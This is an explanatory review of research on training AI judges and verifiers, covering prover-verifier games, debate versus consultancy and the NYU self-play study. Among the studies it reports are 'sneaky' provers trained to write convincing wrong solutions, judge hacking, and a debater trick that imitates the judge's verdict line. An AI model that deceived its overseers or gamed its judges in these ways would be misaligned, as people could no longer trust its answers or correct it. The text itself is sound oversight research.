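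Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can adapt to it, so the prover's best strategy is to send uninformative messages. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question and expecting the prover to respond with its best attack, its best strategy is a complete and sound one, if one exists. In one small test, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send coordinates, and the verifier learned to check that location. Anil and colleagues found that verifiers trained this way resisted deception even when frozen and attacked directly, whereas those trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

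Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models solving arithmetic word problems of grade-school difficulty. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went in rounds, each with two phases:

1. The verifier starts again from its original weights. It compares correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct ones higher. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
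2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover trains against it with PPO. A prompt tells the prover to be either *helpful*, and write a correct solution that the verifier accepts, or *sneaky*, and write a wrong one that it accepts.

The solutions from the second phase are then added to the verifier's training data. This approximates the order recommended in theory, because each prover is trained to find its best attack on a fixed verifier, and the next verifier is trained on the resulting solutions.

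The reward in the second phase depends on both the verifier's score and the true answer. For a batch of solutions to one problem, let *V′* be a solution's score minus the batch average. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where a correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. Suppose four solutions score 2, 1, 0 and −3, which average zero, and only the first is correct. In the helpful role, the first earns +2 and the second −1. In the sneaky role, they earn −2 and +1. The other two earn −1 in either role, so being unconvincing never pays.

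### How the verifier and the sneaky prover changed

One of OpenAI's examples in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna was 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The second mistake is easier to miss because every multiplication is right.

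The sneaky prover needed more training each round to find wrong solutions as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. That might have been a side effect of the two roles sharing weights, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate models only to attack the verifier. These models also needed more steps against later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of the three types of attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of them kept working until round 4.

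The method failed when the verifier was much smaller than the prover or the same size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. When the two were the same size, the verifier stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too well. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both cases.

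Another version dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, much like judge-only training with a judge that learns between rounds. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. The problems were grade-school arithmetic, so this is a severe case of judge hacking. Reaching that point generally took longer in later rounds, so retraining made the verifier harder to hack even without a prover instructed to deceive it.

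### The effect on people checking solutions

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that people could check, a property they call *legibility*. They first trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became accurate but began solving each problem several ways in a row, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible.

To measure legibility, the researchers had 75 contractors make 15,983 judgements on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The contractors had up to 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as on less optimized ones. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct.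 This is decent evidence that what helps a small verifier can also help a hurried person, at least on arithmetic.

The helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's final accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% with training for correctness alone. They avoid most of this "legibility tax" by training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite its solution in a form that the verifier can check. In their tests, which used much smaller models, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the original way. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, and they note that the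 original-style prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

The sneaky prover may also have become better at fooling people. In a pilot study, contractors' accuracy on its solutions fell from round to round. This evidence is weak, because the ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month and fatigue may explain the fall. In the same flawed pilot, people's accuracy did not improve significantly when the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier.

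### What a retrained judge learns

Anthropic and OpenAI both trained the judge on arguments that had fooled it. Anthropic's judge trained only on the debaters' current arguments, so a trick they had abandoned could in principle work again. OpenAI's verifier continued to train on attacks from earlier rounds, but it read one solution at a time, with no opponent to point out flaws. Kirchner and colleagues therefore consider their set-up closer to consultancy than to debate. Their results show that a judge can learn to resist persuasion, but provide little evidence about whether an opponent helps.

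A judge trained on true answers may also learn a shortcut. Kirchner and colleagues saw signs of this when they tried a different reward, which gave a fixed penalty to any solution that did not fit the prover's role. The helpful and sneaky provers drifted into distinct styles, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that it learned to recognise each prover's style instead of checking the mathematics. Even with the main reward, a very small classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, though it did little better than chance in the last round. Anthropic's judge may have taken a similar shortcut with the "at first glance" arguments, by learning that the phrase signals a wrong answer without learning what is wrong with the argument.

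Training a judge alone on the same task is one way to check what the debaters or provers contribute. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) made this comparison in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, with GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and half of the programs contained a subtle bug. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned both models on transcripts in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Every form of interaction they tried, including debate, gave modestly better accuracy than training the verifier alone. The largest gains, around 11%, came from two formats in which the verifier could question one or two provers over several turns.

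Part of that advantage came from a flaw in the training method. The lone verifier rejected too many programs from the start, and training only on its correct verdicts reinforced this bias. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose considerably. The same change had mixed effects on the accuracy of the interactive formats, but it reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong on every attempt. Debate did particularly well on this measure. An opponent may therefore help most with the cases that a judge would otherwise always get wrong, though a single coding task is weak evidence for that.

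### The need for true answers

All these methods require the right answers during training. Anthropic needed them to train the judge, and OpenAI needed them to train both the verifier and the prover. But anyone who has the answers can use them to reward the model directly, and doing so produced the more accurate prover in OpenAI's experiment. When the goal is correct answers, training the judge is therefore worthwhile mainly if the judge will also work on questions whose answers nobody knows. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility will carry over to other kinds of problems, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

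*J-Zero* (2026) tries to train a judge without known correct answers. One model sets tasks, a second solves them, and the judge learns along with both. Only the solver is trained to answer well, so the system can label its answers as better than the task-setter's and teach the judge to prefer them. A judge trained only on such pairs may stop improving once it reaches the solver's level, so *J-Zero* adds a second type of comparison. The labels in the first type reflect only which model usually answers better, and if both models make the same mistake, comparing their answers will not reveal it.

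Researchers at Anthropic planned to train judges on tasks where people can check the answers, then use them on tasks where people can't. Bowman calls it "a big open question" whether this works. Radhakrishnan proposed testing it by first training the debaters and judge together on several tasks with known answers, then freezing the judge and training the debaters further on a new task. The researchers would also know the new task's answers but use them only to measure the judge's accuracy. Because the judge would again be frozen, the debaters could look for mistakes that its earlier training had not corrected.

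## How NYU trained debaters by self-play

Arnesen and colleagues, at New York University (NYU), trained their judge on the verdicts of human judges, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both needed the right answers to train theirs. The NYU team then froze the judge and trained debaters against it, so the right answers were never used to compute the reward.

The NYU researchers ran two-turn debates on the hidden-passage task. Each debater writes an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge reads all four speeches and gives a probability that each answer is correct.

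### A judge that imitates people

The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was overconfident, so its stated probabilities didn't match how often it was right. Those probabilities are also the debaters' reward. If almost every verdict is close to 0% or 100%, a good speech and a slightly better one get nearly the same reward.

GPT-4-Turbo also agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time before any consultancy training. By the earlier formula, that alone caps judge accuracy at 78%, which would have made debate look better by comparison.

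To fix both faults, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Each transcript came with a human judge's verdict and confidence, from 50% to 100%. About 10% of the verdicts may have been wrong. For the consultancies from Khan and colleagues, the model read only the opening speech but learned to predict the verdict the judge gave after the third.

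The fine-tuned judge writes a debater's name and a percentage. The researchers used the probability the model assigned to each debater's name as it wrote the verdict, and ignored the percentage. Before fine-tuning, these probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Afterwards they spread out and were close to perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. This is plausibly because people sometimes disagree about similar transcripts, so a model that predicts their choices has to spread its probability.

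In preliminary tests with one-turn debates, fine-tuning the judge cut the mean squared error of its probabilities from 0.29 to 0.17. A judge that always answered 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the original judge. Fine-tuning also made the judge resistant to two tricks that had each raised its error rate by 10 points. One was to begin and end a speech by restating the question with the debater's own answer. The other was to end with a line that imitated the judge's output, such as "Winner: Debater_A". However, the researchers had thought of these tricks themselves, and debaters can learn others during training.

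Training on human verdicts is more realistic than training on true answers, but it works only as well as the people judge. These judges were right about 90% of the time. On questions that often fool people, the model would learn to make the same mistakes.

### From a chat model to a debater

The debaters started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, so apart from their access to the story, they were much weaker than their judge. The original model could read about 8,000 tokens at once, and some of the stories are longer than 10,000, so the researchers used a version that the company GradientAI had extended to 262,000.

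The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, of which 564 came from 97 debates between people and 2,010 came from 335 debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, whose speeches Khan and colleagues had selected with best-of-32. They mixed in 1,716 ordinary instructions and responses so that the model could still follow instructions. This stage was useful because, in preliminary work, older open models often ran out of space before reaching their main argument, and they opened with phrases like "Good morning, judge".

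### Direct preference optimization

The researchers then trained the debaters to win, using a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO). They chose DPO over PPO, which Anthropic had used, because DPO is easier to implement and tune.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a fixed *reference model*, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The known solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each output *y* by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is the output's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

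Rearranging that solution gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, π is the model being trained, and *Z* is the rescaling factor, which depends only on the prompt. Any language model therefore implies a reward, which is high for outputs that are more likely under that model than under the reference model.

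DPO also needs a link between rewards and preferences. It assumes that a judge prefers the first of two outputs with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Elo formula in different units. Because only the difference in rewards matters, *Z* cancels out. If $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ the other, the model learns by minimizing

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

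Each update raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The procedure needs no separate reward model, and the model doesn't have to generate text during training.

In the NYU experiment, the prompt contains the story, the question, the assigned answer and any earlier speeches. Both outputs are speeches for that assigned answer. Training never compares a speech for the right answer with one for the wrong answer, so it teaches the debater how to argue for its assigned answer but not which answer to choose.

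### Branching rollouts

DPO needs pairs of speeches written in the same situation, and an ordinary debate provides only one speech per situation. The researchers solved this with *branching rollouts*, in which one debater, the target, writes two speeches at every turn:

1. The target writes two openings, and its opponent writes one. This produces two versions of the first turn, which share the opponent's opening.
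2. In each version, the target writes two second speeches and the opponent writes one.
3. The judge reads the four complete debates that result and gives its confidence in the target's answer for each.

A second speech appears in only one debate, so its value is the judge's confidence after that debate. An opening speech appears in two, so its value is the average of the judge's confidence after each.

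Suppose debates with opening 1 end with confidences of 0.70 and 0.60, and debates with opening 2 end with 0.50 and 0.40. The openings' scores are the averages, 0.65 and 0.45. The researchers also used the same four verdicts to compare the two second speeches that follow each opening, so every debate tree yields three pairs. They used 1,252 questions and had the target argue each side once, which gives 1,252 × 2 × 3 = 7,512 pairs. Generating them takes 22,536 speeches and 10,016 verdicts.

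The tree makes some comparisons fairer than others. Two second speeches in the same branch face the same speeches from the opponent, so any difference in the verdict comes from those two speeches or from noise in the judge. The two openings face the same opposing opening but different second speeches from the opponent, who has read a different opening in each branch. Refutation can therefore affect the reward, because an opening that invites a strong reply loses value. But the opponent writes only one reply to each opening, so an opening can also look good because that reply happened to be poor.

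### Keeping the size of the difference

Standard DPO would record only that opening 1 beat opening 2. It would treat values of 0.66 and 0.64 exactly like values of 0.95 and 0.05. Arnesen and colleagues wanted to use the size of the difference, so they turned it into a *soft preference*:

$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma (C_1 - C_2)\big)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the values of the two speeches and γ, set at 7 for debate, controls how strongly a difference counts. For the two openings, P = σ(7 × 0.20) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80.

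| Pair | Values | Target preference |
|---|---|---|
| The two openings | 0.65 and 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Second speeches after opening 1 | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Second speeches after opening 2 | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.67 |

The model has its own preference for the first speech, $P_\theta$, which is the σ term in the DPO formula. The new loss is the cross-entropy between the two preferences:

$$L = -P \ln P_\theta - (1-P)\ln(1-P_\theta)$$

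It is smallest when $P_\theta$ equals *P*. Setting *P* to 1 gives back standard DPO.

The strength of each update depends on the gap between *P* and $P_\theta$. At the start of training, the model matches its reference, so $P_\theta$ is 0.5. The gap for the two openings is then 0.30, compared with 0.50 under standard DPO. For speeches valued at 0.66 and 0.64, the target is about 0.53, so the model hardly changes, whereas the gap under standard DPO would still be 0.50.

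The soft target also limits how far training pushes the probabilities of the two openings apart. With β at 0.5, as in the experiment, the model reaches the target preference of 0.80 once the ratio of opening 1's probability to opening 2's is about 16 times what it was at the start. Under standard DPO, the loss keeps falling as that ratio grows.

The loss depends only on how the two speeches compare, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster. The researchers therefore added a small fine-tuning term, with a weight of 0.005, to raise the probability of the better speech. This term may not have been necessary. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried a similar term on mathematics and found no benefit. They attributed this to the preferred answers not becoming much less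 likely in their runs anyway.

### Do soft preferences help?

NVIDIA introduced almost the same loss at about the same time. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) calls the method Reward-aware Preference Optimization and presents it as a way to prevent the overfitting caused by ignoring the size of the reward gap. Soft preferences did worse than standard DPO when Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, trained 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on stored pairs of responses. The smaller model beat its starting point 69.1% of the time with soft preferences and 70.5% with standard DPO, and the larger model did so 78.7% and 81.7% of the time.

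Soft preferences may have been more useful for NYU's pairs. Sun and colleagues paired the best of several responses with a random one, while the NYU debater wrote just two speeches each time, so near-ties were probably more common in NYU's data.

A model can also match preferences exactly without favouring the best output. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) includes a toy problem with 100 possible actions. An earlier method with the same kind of loss fitted the data accurately, but the action it chose most often was in a low-reward region. Standard DPO moved towards the high-reward actions.

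### Confidence, its log or its logit

The researchers also had to decide how to turn the judge's confidence *C* into a reward. They tried three options: *C* itself, its logarithm, and its logit, ln(*C*/(1 − *C*)), which is the reward that Anthropic used with PPO. The three treat the same 10-point gain quite differently, as these figures show (before multiplying by γ):

| Rise in confidence | Raw | Log | Logit |
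|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

The log gives most weight to improving a debate that is nearly lost, while the logit gives most weight both to that and to making an already convinced judge more certain.

To compare them, Arnesen and colleagues ran one round of training with each option and one with standard DPO. They adjusted γ so that the three soft versions put the same total weight on the preferred speeches. The debater trained with the logit won 76% of its debates against the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and 71% against the one trained with standard DPO. The debater trained with the log won 79% and 67%. Against the debater trained on raw confidence, the two won 42% and 41% of their debates, respectively.

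A single run of each is weak evidence for choosing between the three, although the advantage over standard DPO is larger. The comparison may have slightly favored raw confidence, because the debater with the higher average confidence across both sides of the question won each match-up, and this reward measures that confidence.

### Two rounds of training

In the first round, the researchers trained the model from supervised fine-tuning on 7,512 pairs it had generated. The resulting debater then generated another 7,512. For the second round, they shuffled both sets together and trained the model from supervised fine-tuning again, this time on all 15,024 pairs. They used the first-round debater only to produce better data and did not train it further. All the debaters whose results the paper analyses are checkpoints from the second round.

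To save memory, the researchers left the model's original weights unchanged and trained only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to its layers. The adapters had a rank of 128, and each update used 32 pairs. The researchers set the learning rate at 10⁻⁵, but lowered it for the second round of debate training because that produced a stronger debater. They also published their code.

### Training the consultant

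The comparison model went through the same stages. It was trained on 2,530 consultant speeches and 1,686 ordinary instructions, then with DPO against the same frozen judge. It practised assigned consultancy in two speeches and was prompted to add new material in the second. The reward was the judge's confidence in its assigned answer.

After a short search over settings, the researchers used a γ of 10 for the consultant instead of 7. The same difference in confidence then gave a more extreme target, so a gap of 0.20 gives 0.88 instead of 0.80. They also tried a lower learning rate for the consultant's second round, but it did not raise the win rate.

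For consultancy, the judge received different instructions, which said that the consultant was defending a wrong answer half the time and that the judge should trust only verified quotations. The judge was also to "reason from absence" by rejecting the consultant's answer if it would have expected stronger arguments for a correct one. Together with the fine-tuning, these instructions make the comparison a tougher test of debate than one in which the consultant's judge believes almost anything.

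### What training on stored speeches leaves out

The NYU debater learned from speeches that earlier versions of it had written. In online reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes new outputs after every update or every few updates, and the judge scores them. If the NYU debater began to exaggerate a trick halfway through a round of training, the judge never scored the exaggerated version, so the reward could neither reinforce nor penalize it. The opposing speeches in the training data also came from earlier models, which had never faced any new line of attack the debater learned. The researchers refreshed the data only once, so the debater and its opponent had few chances to adapt to each other.

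Offline training usually produces weaker models than online training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on four datasets in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using a method closely related to DPO. Online training did better for the same amount of change to the model, and its best results were also better. The offline models were better at recognising which of two responses people would prefer, but worse at writing good ones. Using larger models did not close the gap. Training on data similar to what the starting model would write helped, which supports NYU's decision to collect its first set of speeches from its own starting model.

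More frequent refreshing might have recovered most of the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on a benchmark called Math500:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4% |
| DPO on stored answers | 53.7% |
| DPO with new answers every 100 updates | 58.9% |
| DPO with new answers after every update | 58.7% |

One pass through NYU's first set of pairs takes about 235 updates. The two counts are not strictly comparable because the batches and tasks differ, but NYU's schedule was clearly closer to training on stored answers. Sun and colleagues also found that repeated rounds improved offline training and reduced its disadvantage.

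Online training, the stronger method, is also better at finding a judge's mistakes. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on open-ended requests, with another model scoring the responses, the models trained online wrote increasingly long answers because the scoring model gave longer answers higher scores. Sun and colleagues saw a more serious failure when they trained online against a reward model that had learned to imitate their "true" reward model. The imitation's scores kept rising while the true scores fell, and the trained model ended up barely better than when it started.

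NYU's method therefore optimizes debaters against the judge less strongly than online reinforcement learning would. It may understate how much debaters can improve and miss ways of fooling the judge that would appear only with longer training and newly generated speeches. Kenton and colleagues (2026) have since trained a proposer and critic fully online, though on mathematics instead of hidden passages.

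## What NYU's training did to judge accuracy in debate and in consultancy

Arnesen and colleagues tested the trained models on 433 questions from the hard part of QuALITY's validation set, after removing questions that overlapped with the training transcripts. To see how accuracy changed with skill, they compared *checkpoints*, which are copies of each model saved at different stages of the second round of training. As the debaters became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The consultants also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy in consultancy did not detectably change.

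### Better debaters, slightly better verdicts

The debater checkpoints played a tournament against one another, arguing each question twice with the sides swapped. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings and used those to calculate each checkpoint's chance of beating an average one. That chance was 31% for the model with only supervised fine-tuning and 67% for the fully trained model. When these two debated each other, the fully trained model won 82.5% of the time.

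To measure judge accuracy, the researchers had each checkpoint debate a copy of itself. The judge was frozen and had not been trained on these debaters' speeches, so the four-point rise in accuracy must come from the debaters. At Anthropic, by contrast, the rise came from training the judge.

The paper reports a p-value below one in a million for this rise. However, four points on 433 questions is only about 17 verdicts. Even if all 17 had changed from wrong to right, a simple test that counted each question once would give a p-value of about 15 in a million, so the reported figure must pool repeated debates or several checkpoints. The reported p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the trend in this training run, but it cannot show how much a second run would differ.

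The rise in accuracy is also small compared with the debaters' gain in persuasiveness. An 82.5% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, which would fit its average of 77% over training, the correct side's lead over the incorrect side grew by only about 40 points. The two scales do not match exactly, because the tournament scored debates in pairs, but most of what the debaters learned seems to have helped them whichever answer they defended.

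### More persuasive consultants, the same accuracy

A consultant wins when the judge gives the consultant's assigned answer a probability above 50%. The win rate rose from 36% to about 50% (50% in the paper's results, 52% in its discussion). It probably started low because the judge had learned from transcripts of people and GPT-4-Turbo, and a small model's speeches looked weak or unfamiliar by comparison. Some of the improvement may just come from overcoming that initial disadvantage.

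Training the consultant neither helped the judge nor measurably lowered the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues found a decline with best-of-N consultants, and the difference is likely because NYU's judge was less gullible.

Steady accuracy can still hide a change in which mistakes the judge makes. Accuracy in consultancy averaged 68% over training. If it was 68% at both the start and the end, the earlier formulas for win rate and judge accuracy give the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepted:

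| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant's win rate | 36% | 50% |
| Correct answers accepted | 54% | 68% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18% | 32% |

The judge would have accepted 14 more of every 100 correct answers and 14 more of every 100 wrong ones. These changes count equally in the accuracy score, but anyone mainly worried about a model convincing a judge of false answers would care more that the share of wrong answers accepted had nearly doubled.

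The formulas also show that the judge had room to improve. At a win rate of 36%, accuracy cannot exceed 86%, because the judge must reject some correct answers. At a win rate of 50%, accuracy could reach 100%. Training raised this maximum, but accuracy did not rise with it.

### Three versions of consultancy

In debate, unlike in assigned consultancy, the judge hears a case for both answers and can compare them directly, the debaters can reply to each other, and they have trained against an opponent. To separate these effects, Arnesen and colleagues presented the consultants' speeches to the judge in three ways. They used the same trained consultant for all three, so only the judging changed.

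*Single consultancy* is the ordinary version. The judge reads two speeches for one answer and decides whether to believe them.

*Ensembled consultancy* uses two single consultancies on the same question, one for each answer. The judge evaluates them separately, and the researchers average the results. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a 70% probability after reading the case for it, and gives the wrong answer 60% after reading the case for that one, leaving 40% for the correct one. The first verdict is right and the second is wrong, but the correct answer averages (70% + 40%)/2 = 55%, so the combined verdict is right. The combined verdict is right whenever the judge finds the case for the correct answer more convincing than the case for the wrong one, so trusting both consultants too much by the same amount doesn't change it.

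In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript and can weigh them against each other. The transcript looks like a debate, except that neither consultant has read the other's speeches.

The researchers also split the questions by difficulty. They asked the debater from supervised fine-tuning which answer it would rather defend, and it picked the correct one 66% of the time. They called these questions easy and the rest hard. These are the judge's accuracy figures, averaged over all checkpoints:

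| Format | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy. Hearing both cases separately accounts for four of those points, and comparing the cases directly accounts for another three. That leaves only two points for everything specific to debate, including the training against an opponent and the chance to reply. Earlier studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues compared debate only with single consultancy, so much of the advantage they found might have come from letting the judge hear both sides.

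The difference was probably larger than two points by the end of training, because the two-point figure is an average over checkpoints and judge accuracy was rising in debate but not in double consultancy.

Nearly all of that difference comes from the hard questions, where debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easy ones. This is encouraging, since overseers most need help where the model itself would choose wrongly. Accuracy rose with debater skill on both easy and hard questions. But the split between easy and hard is rough, because a model that picks correctly between two options 66% of the time may be guessing on many questions, so some count as "easy" only because it guessed right.

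A second consultant may help only if it defends a different answer. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant on programming problems, but this did not close the gap with debate. Their consultants chose their own answers, so the second did not have to defend a different one. NYU's version guarantees a case for each answer, but someone must first supply the two answers.

### Why rebuttal added little

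Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because one debater could expose the other's false claims. The NYU debaters had a second speech for this purpose, but it made little difference. When Arnesen and colleagues trained another model for debates with only one speech per side, the judge was just as accurate. Two 2024 studies of prompted models, one by Khan and colleagues and one by Kenton and colleagues, had also found no clear benefit from extra rounds.

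Either the debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge did not use good refutations. The published transcripts, which cover two randomly chosen questions, suggest that the debaters were the problem. One question is whether a man wanted his girlfriend to marry him forever or to live with him for a while. A trained debater quoted a proposal the man had rehearsed, about "needing a wife for at least a year or two", as evidence that he wanted to marry her forever. The obvious reply is that a year or two is not forever. Its opponent instead claimed that the quotation was not in the story, then quoted the same sentence as the real version. The software had marked both quotations as genuine.

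The other debate is about how many times two characters run into each other. One debater denied that they met in a particular scene, while quoting a sentence in which one sits down across from the other. Its opponent had complained in its opening speech that the first debater lacked evidence, before it could have read any of the first debater's case. The models had picked up the language of refutation but were not much good at refuting arguments.

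Two debates are too few to confirm the finding, and it may not hold for better debaters. Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments but helped in some of Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N tests. Kenton and colleagues found in their 2026 training runs that an extra debate round could compensate for a weaker judge.

### A comparison in which only the training differs

The one-speech experiment also provides the best evidence that debate training itself is useful. With one speech each, neither model can reply to the other, so debate and double consultancy have the same format and differ only in how the models were trained. Training rewarded consultants for speeches that the judge read alone, and debaters for speeches that the judge read next to an opponent's.

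At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate in debate and in consultancy. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint. The differences were statistically significant except in comparisons with the final consultancy checkpoint, which is the natural one to compare with a fully trained debater. Accuracy with one-speech consultants also tended to rise during training, although this could easily be due to chance.

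An opponent can affect what a debater learns even if the two never respond to each other. An unsupported claim may sound reasonable alone but weak next to a speech full of quotations, so training would favour the better-supported speech. Arnesen and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it fits how the models' speeches changed.

### Debaters quoted more, consultants repeated themselves

The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the model from supervised fine-tuning. The fully trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this figure varied so much that it was barely significant. The consultant was prompted for new material in its second speech, but 98% of what it quoted there had already appeared in its first.

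In the two published examples, the trained consultant's second speech repeats the first almost word for word. In one, about whether a man called Bbulas rigged a lottery out of jealousy, the consultant quotes the line "You've had your eye on her for some time" and attributes it first to Bbulas and then to the woman he wanted, but the speaker is the rival accusing Bbulas. The software certified the quotation because the words are in the story, but it does not check who said them. An opponent who had read the story could have pointed out the mistake.

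Arnesen and colleagues argue that rewarding a trick such as repetition will not make verdicts more accurate if the trick works equally well for true and false answers. This would explain why the consultant's win rate rose while accuracy stayed the same. But a debater gains more from quoting the story when defending the correct answer, because the story usually contains better evidence for it.

More quotation doesn't always mean better evidence, however. In the debate about the proposal, the side arguing for marriage quoted, as proof of the man's commitment, a long passage in which he kicks a broken elevator door and limps home to phone the repair staff. A judge that rewards quotations for their length would encourage such padding, though even a badly chosen passage shows the judge a little more of the story.

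### Testing the models on a second judge

The researchers also tested whether the models had learned to persuade in general or only to persuade the judge they trained against. They recalculated win rates with GPT-4o, which had not been fine-tuned, as the judge. Across checkpoints, the correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so debater checkpoints that did better with one judge tended much more consistently to do better with the other.

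Arnesen and colleagues think the debaters may have learned generally useful ways of arguing, while the consultants learned quirks that appealed to one judge. The figures support this, but two other things could have lowered the consultants' correlation. The consultants' win rates covered a range of about 14 points, compared with 36 for the debaters, so random noise would affect their correlation more. If the noise were equally large in both formats, the narrower range alone would reduce a correlation of 0.98 to about 0.88, so this is only a partial explanation. GPT-4o may also have tended to agree with any consultant, as GPT-4-Turbo did before fine-tuning, which would make win rates similar across checkpoints and weaken the correlation. A tendency to agree would not have this effect in debate, where it favours neither side.

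The high correlation for debaters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a trick that fools one model may fool another. Both judges came from OpenAI, and models from one company often make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. This happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

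Using another company's model would help only partly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, that comes to 10/2.89, or about 3.5. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. There is also direct evidence of tricks that transfer, since *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model learned patterns that fooled judges as strong as GPT-4.1.

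The transfer test therefore shows that the debaters' skills were not specific to one judge, but it does not show that the skills were honest. A better test would measure whether GPT-4o's verdicts also became more accurate as the debaters improved. Until that is measured, the rise in the original judge's accuracy is stronger evidence of honest skill.

### Why the earlier results looked different

Earlier in 2024, NYU's Alignment Research Group had published preliminary results that were much less favourable to debate. Judges' accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, but it rose almost as much in double consultancy, and average accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.38). Judges were clearly more accurate with debate than with ensembled consultancy, and they were also more accurate with debate than with single consultancy.

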